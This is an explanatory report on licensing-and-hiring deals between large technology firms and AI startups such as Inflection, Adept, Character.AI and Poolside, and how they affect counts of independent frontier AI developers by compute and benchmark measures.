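# Licensing-and-hiring deals and the number of independent frontier AI developers

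## What the deals are and what counts as an independent frontier developer

In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large technology firm pays a startup for a licence to its technology and hires the startup's key staff, while the startup remains a separate company. These deals became familiar in artificial intelligence in 2024, when Microsoft made one with Inflection in March, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) calls such a deal a "reverse acquihire", and *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls it a "pracquisition", short for "practically an acquisition".

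Those three startups all trained general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few organisations can train the best of these models, so it matters whether the deals reduce that number. The number of developers could affect how hard they race each other, how easily they agree on precautions, and how many people have a say over a very powerful technology.

### How a deal works

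In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to Poolside, a startup that began with an AI agent for programmers, for a licence to the software Poolside used to build its models. *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (TNW, 2026) reports the terms from a letter Poolside sent its investors. Nvidia would offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and invest another $1 billion in the remaining company. The three founders would stay at Poolside, which would pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027 and be free to license the same software to others. A month earlier, Poolside's chief executive had said that fewer than 115 people worked on the model across engineering and research, so the offers probably went to nearly everyone at the company who could build a model.

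In a deal like this, the hiring firm is the larger company, and the absorbed lab is the startup whose founders or researchers it hires. Hutchinson argues that the licence fee mainly compensates the startup's investors, who might otherwise sue the founders and the board for letting the team leave. The licensed technology itself can matter little to the hiring firm. People working on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that they did not know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI. A non-exclusive licence leaves the startup free to find other customers, but the technology is worth much less to them without the engineers who made it.

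Some deals have more parts. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists five in the Inflection deal. Microsoft hired almost the whole team, bought a non-exclusive licence, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend some of the hired staff back to Inflection to provide technical support during a transition period.

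The share of a company's staff that leaves varies widely. Amazon hired the founders and about a quarter of the employees of Covariant, a robotics startup, while Meta hired the chief executive and some of the senior engineers of Scale AI and bought 49% of the company. Some of the targets don't make general-purpose models. Scale AI prepares training data, and two of Nvidia's three deals were with hardware companies. Fridman and TNW together describe nine deals, and only four of them (Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Poolside) involved startups that had set out to build their own general-purpose models. A long list of deals is therefore weak evidence that many frontier developers have disappeared.

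### What a frontier developer is

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Definitions differ considerably on what counts as "near".

One option is to compare models with each other. *Our mission*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers fund, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This rule is deliberately generous, since a developer can be some way behind the leader and still qualify. But a lab that releases an excellent model and then stops will lose its frontier status once a better rival has been in wide use for a year, even though its own model has not got any worse.

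Another option is to measure compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that go into training and running a model. California's 2025 transparency law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), takes this approach. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As chips improve, more organisations will pass a fixed threshold like this, including some that are well behind the leaders. The legislators seem to have anticipated this, because they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

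A third approach considers a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that, under US Executive Order 14409, classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". An organisation could easily count as a frontier developer under one of these definitions but not another, so any count of frontier developers needs to state its cut-off.

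As the frontier advances, the cost of reaching it rises. Poolside's letter to its investors, quoted by the technology newsletter and podcast Latent Space, is unusually specific about this. At the end of 2025 the company had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Poolside believed that 10,000 to 20,000 of those chips would have been enough to rival the best models of the moment, but that the next year's models would need a cluster far more than ten times larger, and that data-centre space was now as hard to get as money. Poolside was explaining why it had given up, so it had some reason to make the frontier sound out of reach, but its investors were in a position to know whether it had lost the cluster.

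### Three senses of independence

People who call an AI lab independent can mean at least three things, and the deals affect them differently.

The simplest test of independence is whether the lab is legally its own company. Absorbed labs usually pass this test. After the Microsoft deal, Inflection's chief operating officer said, as quoted by Hutchinson, "We are a wholly independent company. Microsoft has no investment in our company." GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* reported that Adept also continued as an independent company after its founders left for Amazon.

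In a second, practical sense, a lab is independent if it can still train a frontier model. The Inflection case shows that a lab can lose this ability while remaining legally independent. Fridman describes what is left after such deals as "legally independent but competitively hollowed out". In its Inflection decision, the CMA treated the remaining company as a third party, separate from Microsoft, but concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's capacity to develop models and chatbots. Both findings can hold because an "enterprise" in British merger law is a set of business activities and need not be a legal entity. The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes stale quickly unless someone keeps developing it, so the development team is the core of the business, and a team with its know-how can be enough to count as an enterprise. The CMA then cleared the deal on the separate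 question of whether it would harm competition.

Adept fits that description fairly well. About 20 people remained, according to The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024) includes the company's announcement that it would concentrate on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user, because its original plan would have required a lot of effort to raise money for its own foundation models. A lab can also lose this practical independence with its whole team still in place, as Poolside did when it lost its chips.

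The remaining sense concerns outside power over an otherwise capable lab. A large shareholder, or a cloud company that rents the lab the computers it trains on, may be able to sway its decisions. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, a law firm's commentary, sets out three levels of control in British law: material influence, de facto control and full legal control. In the Inflection case the CMA counted OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's own activities, on the ground that Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it the ability to materially influence OpenAI's policy. Microsoft had acquired "certain rights" through a partnership, as the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) puts it, without buying OpenAI.

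An independent developer is a frontier developer whose decisions on training, release and safety no other developer or large investor can dictate. Material influence would be a less useful test because it is a low bar, and few labs would count as independent. A corporate group counts once, so Google as a whole is an independent developer and Google DeepMind is not counted separately.

The third sense also makes it harder to judge how independent these labs were before the deals. Microsoft had taken part in Inflection's funding rounds and lent it money before hiring its team, and Nvidia had committed up to $1 billion to Poolside ten months before the licence deal. Neither arrangement proves that the investor could dictate the lab's decisions. But both labs already had ties to the companies that later took their staff, so the deals may have removed developers that were not fully independent.

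### From the number of developers to racing, agreement and control

The worry about these deals depends on two claims, either of which can be false even if the other is true. The first is that a deal reduces the number of independent developers. The second is that having fewer independent developers changes how the remaining ones behave, or who holds power over the technology.

The second link depends largely on race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead. Suppose a company has a new model ready and would like two more months to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If the company waits, it loses customers and perhaps its lead, and it bears that loss alone. If the model does contribute to a disaster, most of the harm falls on other people. A company with no close rival can wait more easily. Speed and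 safety do not always conflict, since customers also dislike unreliable products and some safety work makes a model more useful. They conflict most over precautions that take time and that no customer will pay for.

Having fewer developers might reduce racing, but two evenly matched rivals could well push each other harder than eight companies trailing a clear leader. Coordination on safety, meaning agreement among developers on safeguards, testing, disclosure or pace, should be easier in a small group, where each member can watch the others. A small number looks most worrying when it comes to control, because fewer people would decide how everyone else encounters advanced AI.

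A count of developers also leaves out their size. Concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of the capability, compute or sales in a field, can rise while the number of firms stays the same if the largest grows faster than the others. Competition regulators are wary of counting for much the same reason. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* set no fixed number of remaining competitors at which a merger becomes unacceptable, although the CMA is more likely to object in some situations, such as a fall from four to three that involves the market leader.

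### What the lab would have become without the deal

Whether a deal reduces the number of independent frontier developers depends on what would have happened without it, which economists and lawyers call the counterfactual. An absorbed lab stops training frontier models, but that alone doesn't show that the deal reduced the number, because the lab might have stopped anyway. The CMA makes the same comparison in merger cases, where it judges a loss of competition relative to the counterfactual.

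Observers disagree about whether the companies in these deals were in trouble. Fridman maintains that the deals all targeted successful companies that weren't desperate for a way out, and points to Inflection, which had more than a million users, over $1.5 billion from investors and a valuation above $4 billion. Goldman (2024), in *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign*, saw the same three deals of 2024 as a symptom of startups in trouble, because the cost of computing power forced them to keep raising enormous sums to survive. These views are partly compatible, since a company can have a high valuation and a product people like and still be unable to pay for its next model. Fridman's evidence bears on whether Inflection was a promising business, but not on whether it would have been at the frontier two years later.

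Without a deal, a lab might have stayed at the frontier on its own, given up large models and survived as a smaller software company, sold itself to someone else, or closed. The deal removes an independent frontier developer only in the first case. Let *p* be the chance that the lab would otherwise have been an independent frontier developer at a given date. The deal may also add a developer, if the team brings a hiring firm that was behind up to the frontier. Let *q* be the chance that the hiring firm is an independent frontier developer at that date only because of the deal. If the absorbed lab drops out, the expected net loss is *p* − *q* developers. Three deals with a *p* of one in three and a *q* of zero would therefore remove one developer on average, while a simple count of deals would give three. The estimate also depends on the date chosen, because a lab with a good chance of keeping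 up for one more year may have had almost no chance of keeping up for three.

Even a list of existing labs leaves out the deals' possible effects on companies that don't exist yet. Siegel Singh (2026) argues in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* that early employees who do well out of one startup often use the money to start another, and that these deals weaken the cycle by leaving many employees with little. But Hutchinson notes that investors who get their money back quickly may be able to put it into another company.

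Regulators have some experience estimating *p*, since merging companies often argue that one of them was about to fail. The CMA has asked whether the firm would have left the market anyway and whether anyone else would have bought it or its assets, and it says relatively few cases have met the conditions. The second question matters here because an absorbed lab's realistic alternative may have been a deal with a different hiring firm. Adept, for example, had reportedly approached both Meta and Microsoft before the Amazon deal. The CMA is also more likely to trust internal documents that support a company's case if they were written before the merger was being considered. Adept's and Poolside's statements about the cost of staying at the frontier therefore deserve some caution, since both companies made them while announcing or explaining a deal.

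Nobody can observe *p* directly, and there have been too few deals to estimate it statistically. Case histories can show what condition a lab was in when its team left. Counts of developers show whether the total fell, but not why. Official investigations draw on private company documents, but they examined competition for customers, which is only loosely related to safety. The evidence on the second link comes from mathematical models, experiments and what developers have done since 2024. Models can vary the number of racers while holding everything else fixed, but they are only as good as their assumptions. The stakes in experiments are small. Developers' conduct since 2024 is more realistic evidence but much harder to interpret, because the technology, the money and the politics all changed over the same years. Questions of control depend on ownership and contracts, and the documents can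 show who has the right to decide but seldom how anyone would use it.

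## What became of the labs whose teams were hired away

Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Poolside all set out to build their own general-purpose models and then lost their research teams to larger companies. This section starts with Poolside, although its deal was the last of the four, because its founders told their investors how much money and how many chips they had needed. Nobody at the other three labs has been as specific, and Poolside's figures give a rough way to judge how close those labs were to being unable to continue.

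### Poolside and Nvidia, August 2026

Poolside began in 2023, aiming to be the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of mental work. In *Inside the Model Factory*, a July 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, co-founder Eiso Kant said that before the company legally existed, a large technology firm had discussed supplying it with compute in return for permanent access to its work, much as Microsoft had done with OpenAI. The founders decided to raise the money themselves.

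By the time of the interview, Poolside had a good small model, Laguna S. It had 118 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and used 8 billion of them at a time. Poolside took it from the start of training to launch in eight weeks, and on some benchmarks it beat a model almost ten times its size from Thinking Machines, another American startup. That is impressive work for fewer than 70 researchers, but Kant didn't claim that it put Poolside among the leaders. He said Poolside had been free to switch to open-weight models at the start of 2026 because "we were not at the frontier", and that a company at the frontier would have had too much capital at stake to change its mind.

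In October 2025, Poolside was training on roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips and had arranged for 40,000 of the newer GB300s through the cloud company CoreWeave, according to TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025). Nvidia's specifications indicate that a GB300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as an H200, so the new cluster would have given Poolside roughly ten times its existing compute. As the other half of the arrangement, CoreWeave would take a 15-year lease on the first part of a data-centre campus that Poolside was planning in West Texas, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

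All of this depended on $2 billion that Poolside tried and failed to raise in six weeks at the end of 2025. That was four times the $500 million it had raised about a year and a half before the interview.

In their letter to investors, the founders explained that they didn't simply try again because they expected the next year's models to need far more than ten times the 10,000 to 20,000 chips that would have been enough in 2026. If the going rate was $2 billion for 40,000 chips, then 100,000 to 200,000 would have cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and the founders expected to need more. This estimate is crude because the founders didn't specify in the letter how many months of use the $2 billion would have bought, but it gives a sense of what they meant by "capital requirements went vertical" when they wrote to investors.

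There is some reason to trust this account, because Poolside had announced the cluster ten months before the deal, when it had nothing to excuse. The July interview fits less well. Kant already knew that the cluster was gone, yet still talked about catching up to the frontier. A much larger model, Laguna M, had started a 39-day training run the day before, two bigger sizes were to follow, and Poolside was hiring for every kind of research role. Founders have reasons to sound hopeful on a podcast and resigned when explaining a $6 billion licence. Still, the interview and the letter are consistent on the main point, that Poolside was behind the frontier in 2026 and had no cluster with which it could catch up. It is the clearest case of a lab that had fallen out of the frontier race before its deal, even though it was still training models when Nvidia made its offer.

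Nvidia makes the chips Poolside needed, was already an investor, and eventually agreed to pay three times the $2 billion Poolside had failed to raise. It could presumably have provided that $2 billion itself if it had badly wanted Poolside to keep competing as an independent lab, though the cost of the next cluster may have given it sound reasons not to. When the hiring firm is also an investor and the main supplier, a startup's shortage of money and chips partly reflects that firm's own choices.

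PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* reports that the 109 job offers went to people who had worked on the Laguna models. Bloomberg's account of the deal, which is based on its own sources and relayed in Chinese by 杨 in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, matches the letter on the licence fee, the separate $1 billion investment and the rough number of offers. The number of people who moved could be lower, since some may have declined.

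The three founders stayed with the company, which Nvidia's investment valued at $12 billion, a surprising price given that it may have no model developers left. In a letter to investors, they said they were "not ready to share the updated vision" and did not promise to train large models again. They also hinted at a move towards science, because they expect open models to make human-level work such as programming and accounting very cheap, and profits to come from problems that need real-world experiments. TNW reports that Poolside Infrastructure Company, spun out in January 2026, is building a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Texas.

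Nvidia was already a substantial developer. In June 2026, after several months of work, it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters (NVIDIA, 2026). The education company DeepLearning.AI judged in *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* that the model put an American developer back into a field where the best recent open-weight models had been Chinese. Ten days before the Poolside news, BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) reported that Nvidia was working on a successor.

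Poolside's engineers are to work on Nemotron, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026). They came early enough to make a difference to the next version. In mid-August, Nvidia had settled only some of the training data and design for Nemotron 4 and had not begun the final training run, according to an article in *The Information* cited in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발* (박, 2026). The deal therefore strengthened an existing programme. Nvidia wanted the model to compete with the best open models in the world, not to overtake the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

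### Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024

Inflection has the best claim to have been a frontier developer when its team left. Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. In November 2023 the company announced Inflection-2, trained on 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips using about 10^25 arithmetic operations. That was a very large training run for 2023, though only a tenth of the threshold California later put into law. On 7 March 2024 Inflection announced Inflection-2.5, which reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average score on a set of benchmarks using 40% as much training compute. GPT-4 was a year old by then and a model from Anthropic had just outscored it on several tests, so Inflection was close behind the leaders but not level with them. On 19 March Microsoft announced that it was hiring Suleyman and most of the team.

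Inflection also had much better prospects for compute than Poolside would have. When it raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, it announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s. An H100 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H200, so the full cluster would have matched roughly 9,000 GB300s, slightly fewer than Poolside's founders thought necessary to rival the best models of mid-2026. With those chips, Inflection could plausibly have stayed near the frontier through 2024 and perhaps 2025. After that it would have needed a far larger cluster, but its chatbot, Pi, was free, so it had little revenue to attract the investment.

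No letter like Poolside's shows whether Inflection's founders had already concluded that they couldn't afford the next step, but the price suggests they had some doubts. Bloomberg and other outlets reported that Microsoft paid about $650 million, around a sixth of Inflection's last valuation, nearly all of it for the licence. Founders and investors who were confident of raising another billion would probably have held out for more.

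Inflection, whose models had been close to GPT-4, turned to selling AI tools to businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White. In November 2024, within eight months of the deal, White told TechCrunch that the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of frontier models.

Microsoft, which had relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, put Suleyman in charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist. In August 2025 the division released MAI-1-preview, its first foundation model trained entirely in-house, using about 15,000 H100s. The model entered LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, in thirteenth place for text. That was a modest result for a team that had spent 17 months at one of the richest companies in the world. Later that year, a revised agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own, and Suleyman set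 up a "superintelligence" team to do so. He was still Microsoft's AI chief in late 2026.

Microsoft is the only one of the four hiring firms whose programme for building large models grew mainly out of the team it hired. If that programme reaches the frontier and stays there without OpenAI, the Inflection deal will have replaced one developer with another that is much richer but has a large stake in a competitor.

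### Adept and Amazon, June 2024

Adept wanted to build AI that could use software the way a person does. Its first model, ACT-1, operated a web browser in response to written requests. The startup raised about $415 million in all, including a $350 million round in March 2023 that valued it at more than $1 billion.

Adept came close to the frontier in one area. In January 2024 it announced Fuyu-Heavy, a model that handled both images and text, and ranked it third in the world among such models, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra. Adept estimated that those two were 10 to 20 times larger. Fuyu-Heavy was efficient and did well on the tasks Adept cared about, but the size gap also shows that Adept would have needed many times more compute to train at the leaders' scale.

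There is less evidence about Adept's finances than about Poolside's, but it supports the same conclusion. Adept's announcement mentioned the burden of fundraising but gave no sum or deadline. Its reported approaches to Meta and Microsoft suggest that the founders had been looking for a larger partner, and that Amazon did not lure them from a company they were content to keep running. Amazon reportedly paid about $330 million, less than Adept had raised from investors.

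*Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that by October 2024 the small team that stayed behind was giving up model development too.

David Luan, Adept's chief executive, went on to run a new Amazon AI lab in San Francisco. In March 2025 the lab released Nova Act, a model that operates a web browser, which is very close to what Adept had set out to make. Amazon already had other teams working on general-purpose models and had launched its Nova family before Nova Act appeared, so the people from Adept added a speciality to existing work. Luan left Amazon in early 2026, less than two years after arriving. A company that hires researchers can't stop them from leaving, and someone who left one startup for a large company may well leave to found another.

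### Character.AI and Google, August 2024

Character.AI let people chat with invented or famous characters. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the 2017 paper behind the design of nearly all modern language models, told *Forbes* in 2023 that the company was betting on its new models to bring it closer to AGI. It is hard to say how close it got, because Character.AI trained its own large models for conversation and published little that would allow a comparison with GPT-4 on reasoning or programming.

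Goldman reports that Character.AI raised $150 million in March 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, when it had no revenue. That September it was reportedly in talks to raise more at a valuation of over $5 billion, possibly from Google, but the round never happened. In August 2024 its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google, where they had both worked until 2021, and about 30 researchers went with them.

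In October 2024, Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, confirmed that the company would stop building large language models. According to Lazzaro, Perella called the competition "insanely expensive" and told the *Financial Times* that training frontier models was hard to fund even on a very large startup budget. The company switched to other developers' models and concentrated on its chatbots. A new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *WIRED* in August 2025 that the company had given up its founders' goal of AGI.

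Perella spoke two months after the founders left, so the statement doesn't show whether the shortage of money or the loss of the team came first. Without Shazeer, Character.AI would have found it harder to fund and train a new model. The funding round that fell through is better evidence because it happened almost a year before the deal. It suggests investors were already unwilling to pay for the next stage, at least on the terms Character.AI wanted.

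Google paid a total of $2.7 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and many people inside the company saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment. Soon after arriving, he became one of the technical leads of Gemini, Google's main family of models. He may have made Gemini better, and perhaps sped up its arrival, but the deal did not add a frontier developer, because Google was already a leading developer and would have remained one without it.

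### Competitors removed, or struggling teams rehoused?

One reading of these histories is that large companies used their money to get rid of competitors. Lazzaro wrote in October 2024, the day after Character.AI gave up its models, that big technology companies had already eliminated much of the competition. Kazimirov (2025) makes the legal and economic case for this reading in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, arguing that a dominant company doesn't know which startup will eventually threaten it, so it has a reason to invest in several, get to know their founders and take in the promising ones before they grow. Goldman, writing about Character.AI, instead describes big technology companies as giving "a refuge" to founders who could no longer pay for their ambitions.

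Kazimirov proposes some ways to tell the difference, the most useful of which is to look at what the hiring firm does with the people and technology afterwards. In a "killer acquisition", a company buys a potential rival and shuts its work down. None of the four cases looks like that, because the hiring firms wanted these people to build things. Suleyman's team built Microsoft's models, Luan's built an agent for Amazon, Shazeer helped lead Gemini, and Nvidia assigned the Poolside engineers to Nemotron.

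However, this doesn't show that the deals were harmless to competition. A company can value a team and also be glad that it no longer competes. Google would have wanted Shazeer whether or not Character.AI was a threat, and the deal would have had the same effect on the number of independent labs either way.

Kazimirov also treats price as a clue, reasoning that a company that pays well above a startup's value may be paying to remove a competitor. Microsoft and Amazon paid far less than the startups' last valuations, and those prices look more like what a struggling company would fetch than a premium for removing a rival. Google paid 2.7 times Character.AI's last valuation, but it was bidding for one of the best-known researchers in the field, which could explain the premium just as well.

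Nvidia's $6 billion fee is the hardest to interpret. TNW quotes a reporter at *The Information* who found it unclear why the fee was so large. It seems more likely that Nvidia wanted to get a good team quickly than that it wanted to get rid of Laguna, although Laguna competed with Nvidia's Nemotron as another American open-weight model. Nvidia earns its money from chips, and 박 describes its interest in open models as a way to create more chip customers, because companies need chips to adapt an open model. With that strategy, Nvidia gains little from having fewer labs.

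The rescue reading also has a problem, because "failing" is the wrong word for these companies. Inflection and Character.AI had products that many people liked, and Poolside had just released a strong model. Three of them apparently could not pay for their next, much bigger model, though in Inflection's case this is inferred from its low price and lack of revenue.

Trouble raising money doesn't prove that a lab would have dropped out, either. Kant pointed out in the July interview that Anthropic had once struggled to raise $500 million. It found the money and became one of the leaders. If a large company had hired its founders at that point, people would have seen the deal as another rescue and cited the difficult funding round as evidence that Anthropic had no future. Each of the absorbed labs had some chance of a similar recovery, although surely most labs in that position don't do as well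 as Anthropic did.

Two other startups from 2024 better illustrate the usual outcome. Goldman mentions that Cohere had just raised $500 million and Mistral $645 million, both amid doubts about their revenue. Mistral was still independent in March 2026, when it joined a coalition Nvidia had set up to develop open models. So a lab of roughly this size could survive for at least two years without handing its team to a larger company. But DeepLearning.AI's mid-2026 list of the most capable recent open-weight models for building agents included only Chinese models. If Inflection had turned down Microsoft, its most likely future was probably similar to Mistral's, as an independent developer of good models some distance behind the best.

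Much of the disagreement is about which developers to count. If the count includes every company that can train a capable general-purpose model, all four deals were losses, because four teams that did so independently no longer do. The losses are much smaller if only the few developers at the very front count. Take *p* again as the chance that a lab would have been an independent frontier developer in late 2026 without its deal. A generous guess might be one in four for Inflection and one in ten each for Adept and Character.AI. Poolside's own account puts it close to zero. These add up to a little under half a developer, before subtracting anything for the chance that Microsoft reaches the frontier because of the people it hired. The guesses could easily be off by a factor of two, but they would have to be much higher to add up to even two lost developers.

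The same sum for 2025 would be higher, mostly because of Inflection. It had a nearly competitive model and a plan to get enough chips to train another, so the deal may well have removed an independent lab from the leading group a year or two sooner than it would otherwise have left.

### The four cases side by side

| Lab and hiring firm | Position before the deal | Reported payment | Who left | Lab's own large models afterwards | Hiring firm's use of the team |
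|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft (March 2024) | Close behind GPT-4; 22,000-chip cluster planned | About $650 million | Nearly the whole team | Left the frontier race by November 2024 | Started Microsoft's own large-model programme; Suleyman still there in late 2026 |
| Adept, Amazon (June 2024) | Strong on images and text, with much smaller models than the leaders | About $330 million | Founders and much of the team; about 20 people stayed | Giving up model development by October 2024 | Nova Act, a browser agent; Luan left in early 2026 |
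| Character.AI, Google (August 2024) | Own conversational models; larger funding round fell through in 2023 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 researchers | Stopped by October 2024 | Shazeer became a technical lead of Gemini |
| Poolside, Nvidia (August 2026) | Behind the frontier; lost its 40,000-chip cluster | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | Offers to 109 staff; founders stayed | No announced plan to resume | Engineers assigned to Nemotron, an existing programme |

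A lab that loses its researchers will almost certainly stop training large models, whatever its prospects were, so the column on what the labs did afterwards is weaker evidence against the deals than it looks. Plans and budgets from before the negotiations are more informative. The closest examples in the four histories are Poolside's cluster and Character.AI's failed round. Board papers from Inflection in the winter of 2023 would be more useful than anything its executives said later.

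Also, these four cases are known because they ended in deals, so they exclude labs that refused similar offers and labs that ran out of money without attracting one. The deals do the field considerable harm if most labs that turn down an offer go on to prosper, but they do very little harm, and keep some useful teams together, if most of those labs close within a year. Cohere and Mistral are too few to show which is true, and both had just raised the money that the four labs apparently couldn't.

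It is also risky to treat the four cases as repeated trials of the same thing. In early 2024 a lab could get close to GPT-4 with a few thousand chips. By the time Poolside gave up, its founders were talking about clusters of well over 100,000 chips, and they kept their company while their researchers left. An offer that ended a contender in 2024 might have made no difference to the frontier in 2026, because by then so few startups could afford to be near it.

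## How many frontier developers there are, by different counts

The number of frontier developers has probably grown since 2023, despite the deals. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best public model, and no other company had one as good. In December 2026, at least five companies had a public model no more than six months behind the best. Other reasonable counting rules give between two and a dozen developers for 2026, and which companies qualify also depends on the rule.

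### Developers above a compute threshold

Laws often count frontier developers by training compute because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. Training generally takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Poolside's Laguna S, which used 8 billion parameters at a time, would have needed more than 200 trillion tokens to reach that total, so its training compute was almost certainly well below 10^25 operations.

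The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware. California's is ten times higher.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly announced models that probably used at least 10^25 operations. By the end of 2023, three developers had announced one: OpenAI with GPT-4, Google with Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection with Inflection-2. By mid-2025, where the list stops, there were 12. The newcomers were Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, the Chinese startup Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Adept and Character.AI have no model on the list.

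A compute threshold identifies companies with a lot of chips much more reliably than companies with good models. Aramco is on the list, but DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese labs, are not, because they train capable models with unusually little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just short of the threshold. Nvidia qualifies through a model from 2024, although its much better Nemotron 3 Ultra used only about 6.6 × 10^24 operations.

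No known model had passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations by the end of 2023. Since then, xAI's Grok 3 has clearly passed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably has too, at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. Epoch has published two estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one below the threshold (6.4 × 10^25) and one above it (3.8 × 10^26). Published estimates therefore support a count of one to three developers.

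The true number is probably higher, and five is a better guess for late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX took over in February 2026) as the largest American developers by compute. All five have enough chips to pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a few months at most. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would need about a month.

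All of these figures depend heavily on estimates. Epoch gives its highest precision rating to only nine of the 33 models, and none of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When a company discloses too little, Epoch often estimates the model's compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Epoch took only one figure directly from a developer's announcement, Inflection's figure for Inflection-2, which is exactly at the threshold.

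### Developers close to the best model

A count based on benchmarks needs a way to convert scores into time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models across time.

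Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because Moonshot didn't release anything better. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368.

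If a frontier developer is one whose best public model is no more than six months behind the leader, Anthropic, Moonshot and Amazon all qualified on 3 December. OpenAI and Google almost certainly did too, because both scored above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in the new version of its separate Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58 points, while OpenAI had 57, Google 50 and Kimi 46.

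That makes five developers, though Amazon qualified less than a week before the cutoff. The count might be seven with Meta and SpaceXAI. Meta's Muse Wonder scored highest on one of the nine tests in the October index, and AnotherWrapper's *Artificial Analysis Index* (2026), a price-comparison page, listed SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 five points behind the leader in August.

The same rule counts only one developer, OpenAI, at the end of 2023, and would do so even with a nine-month limit. On Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, GPT-4 led for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 but didn't let the public use it until the following February.

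A small change in the cut-off can change the count considerably. On Epoch's scores for mid-June 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within six months of the best. A seven-month limit adds Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, which raises the count from three to seven. A limit of about a year adds DeepSeek and xAI, for a total of nine.

The scores aren't precise enough to settle cases this close. Epoch AI gives Meta's Muse Spark a score of 154.6, with a margin of error from 151 to 162. In another version of the index, which Epoch published with an analysis of open models, Muse Spark scored half a point higher. That would have cut its lag in June from just over six months to a little over four.

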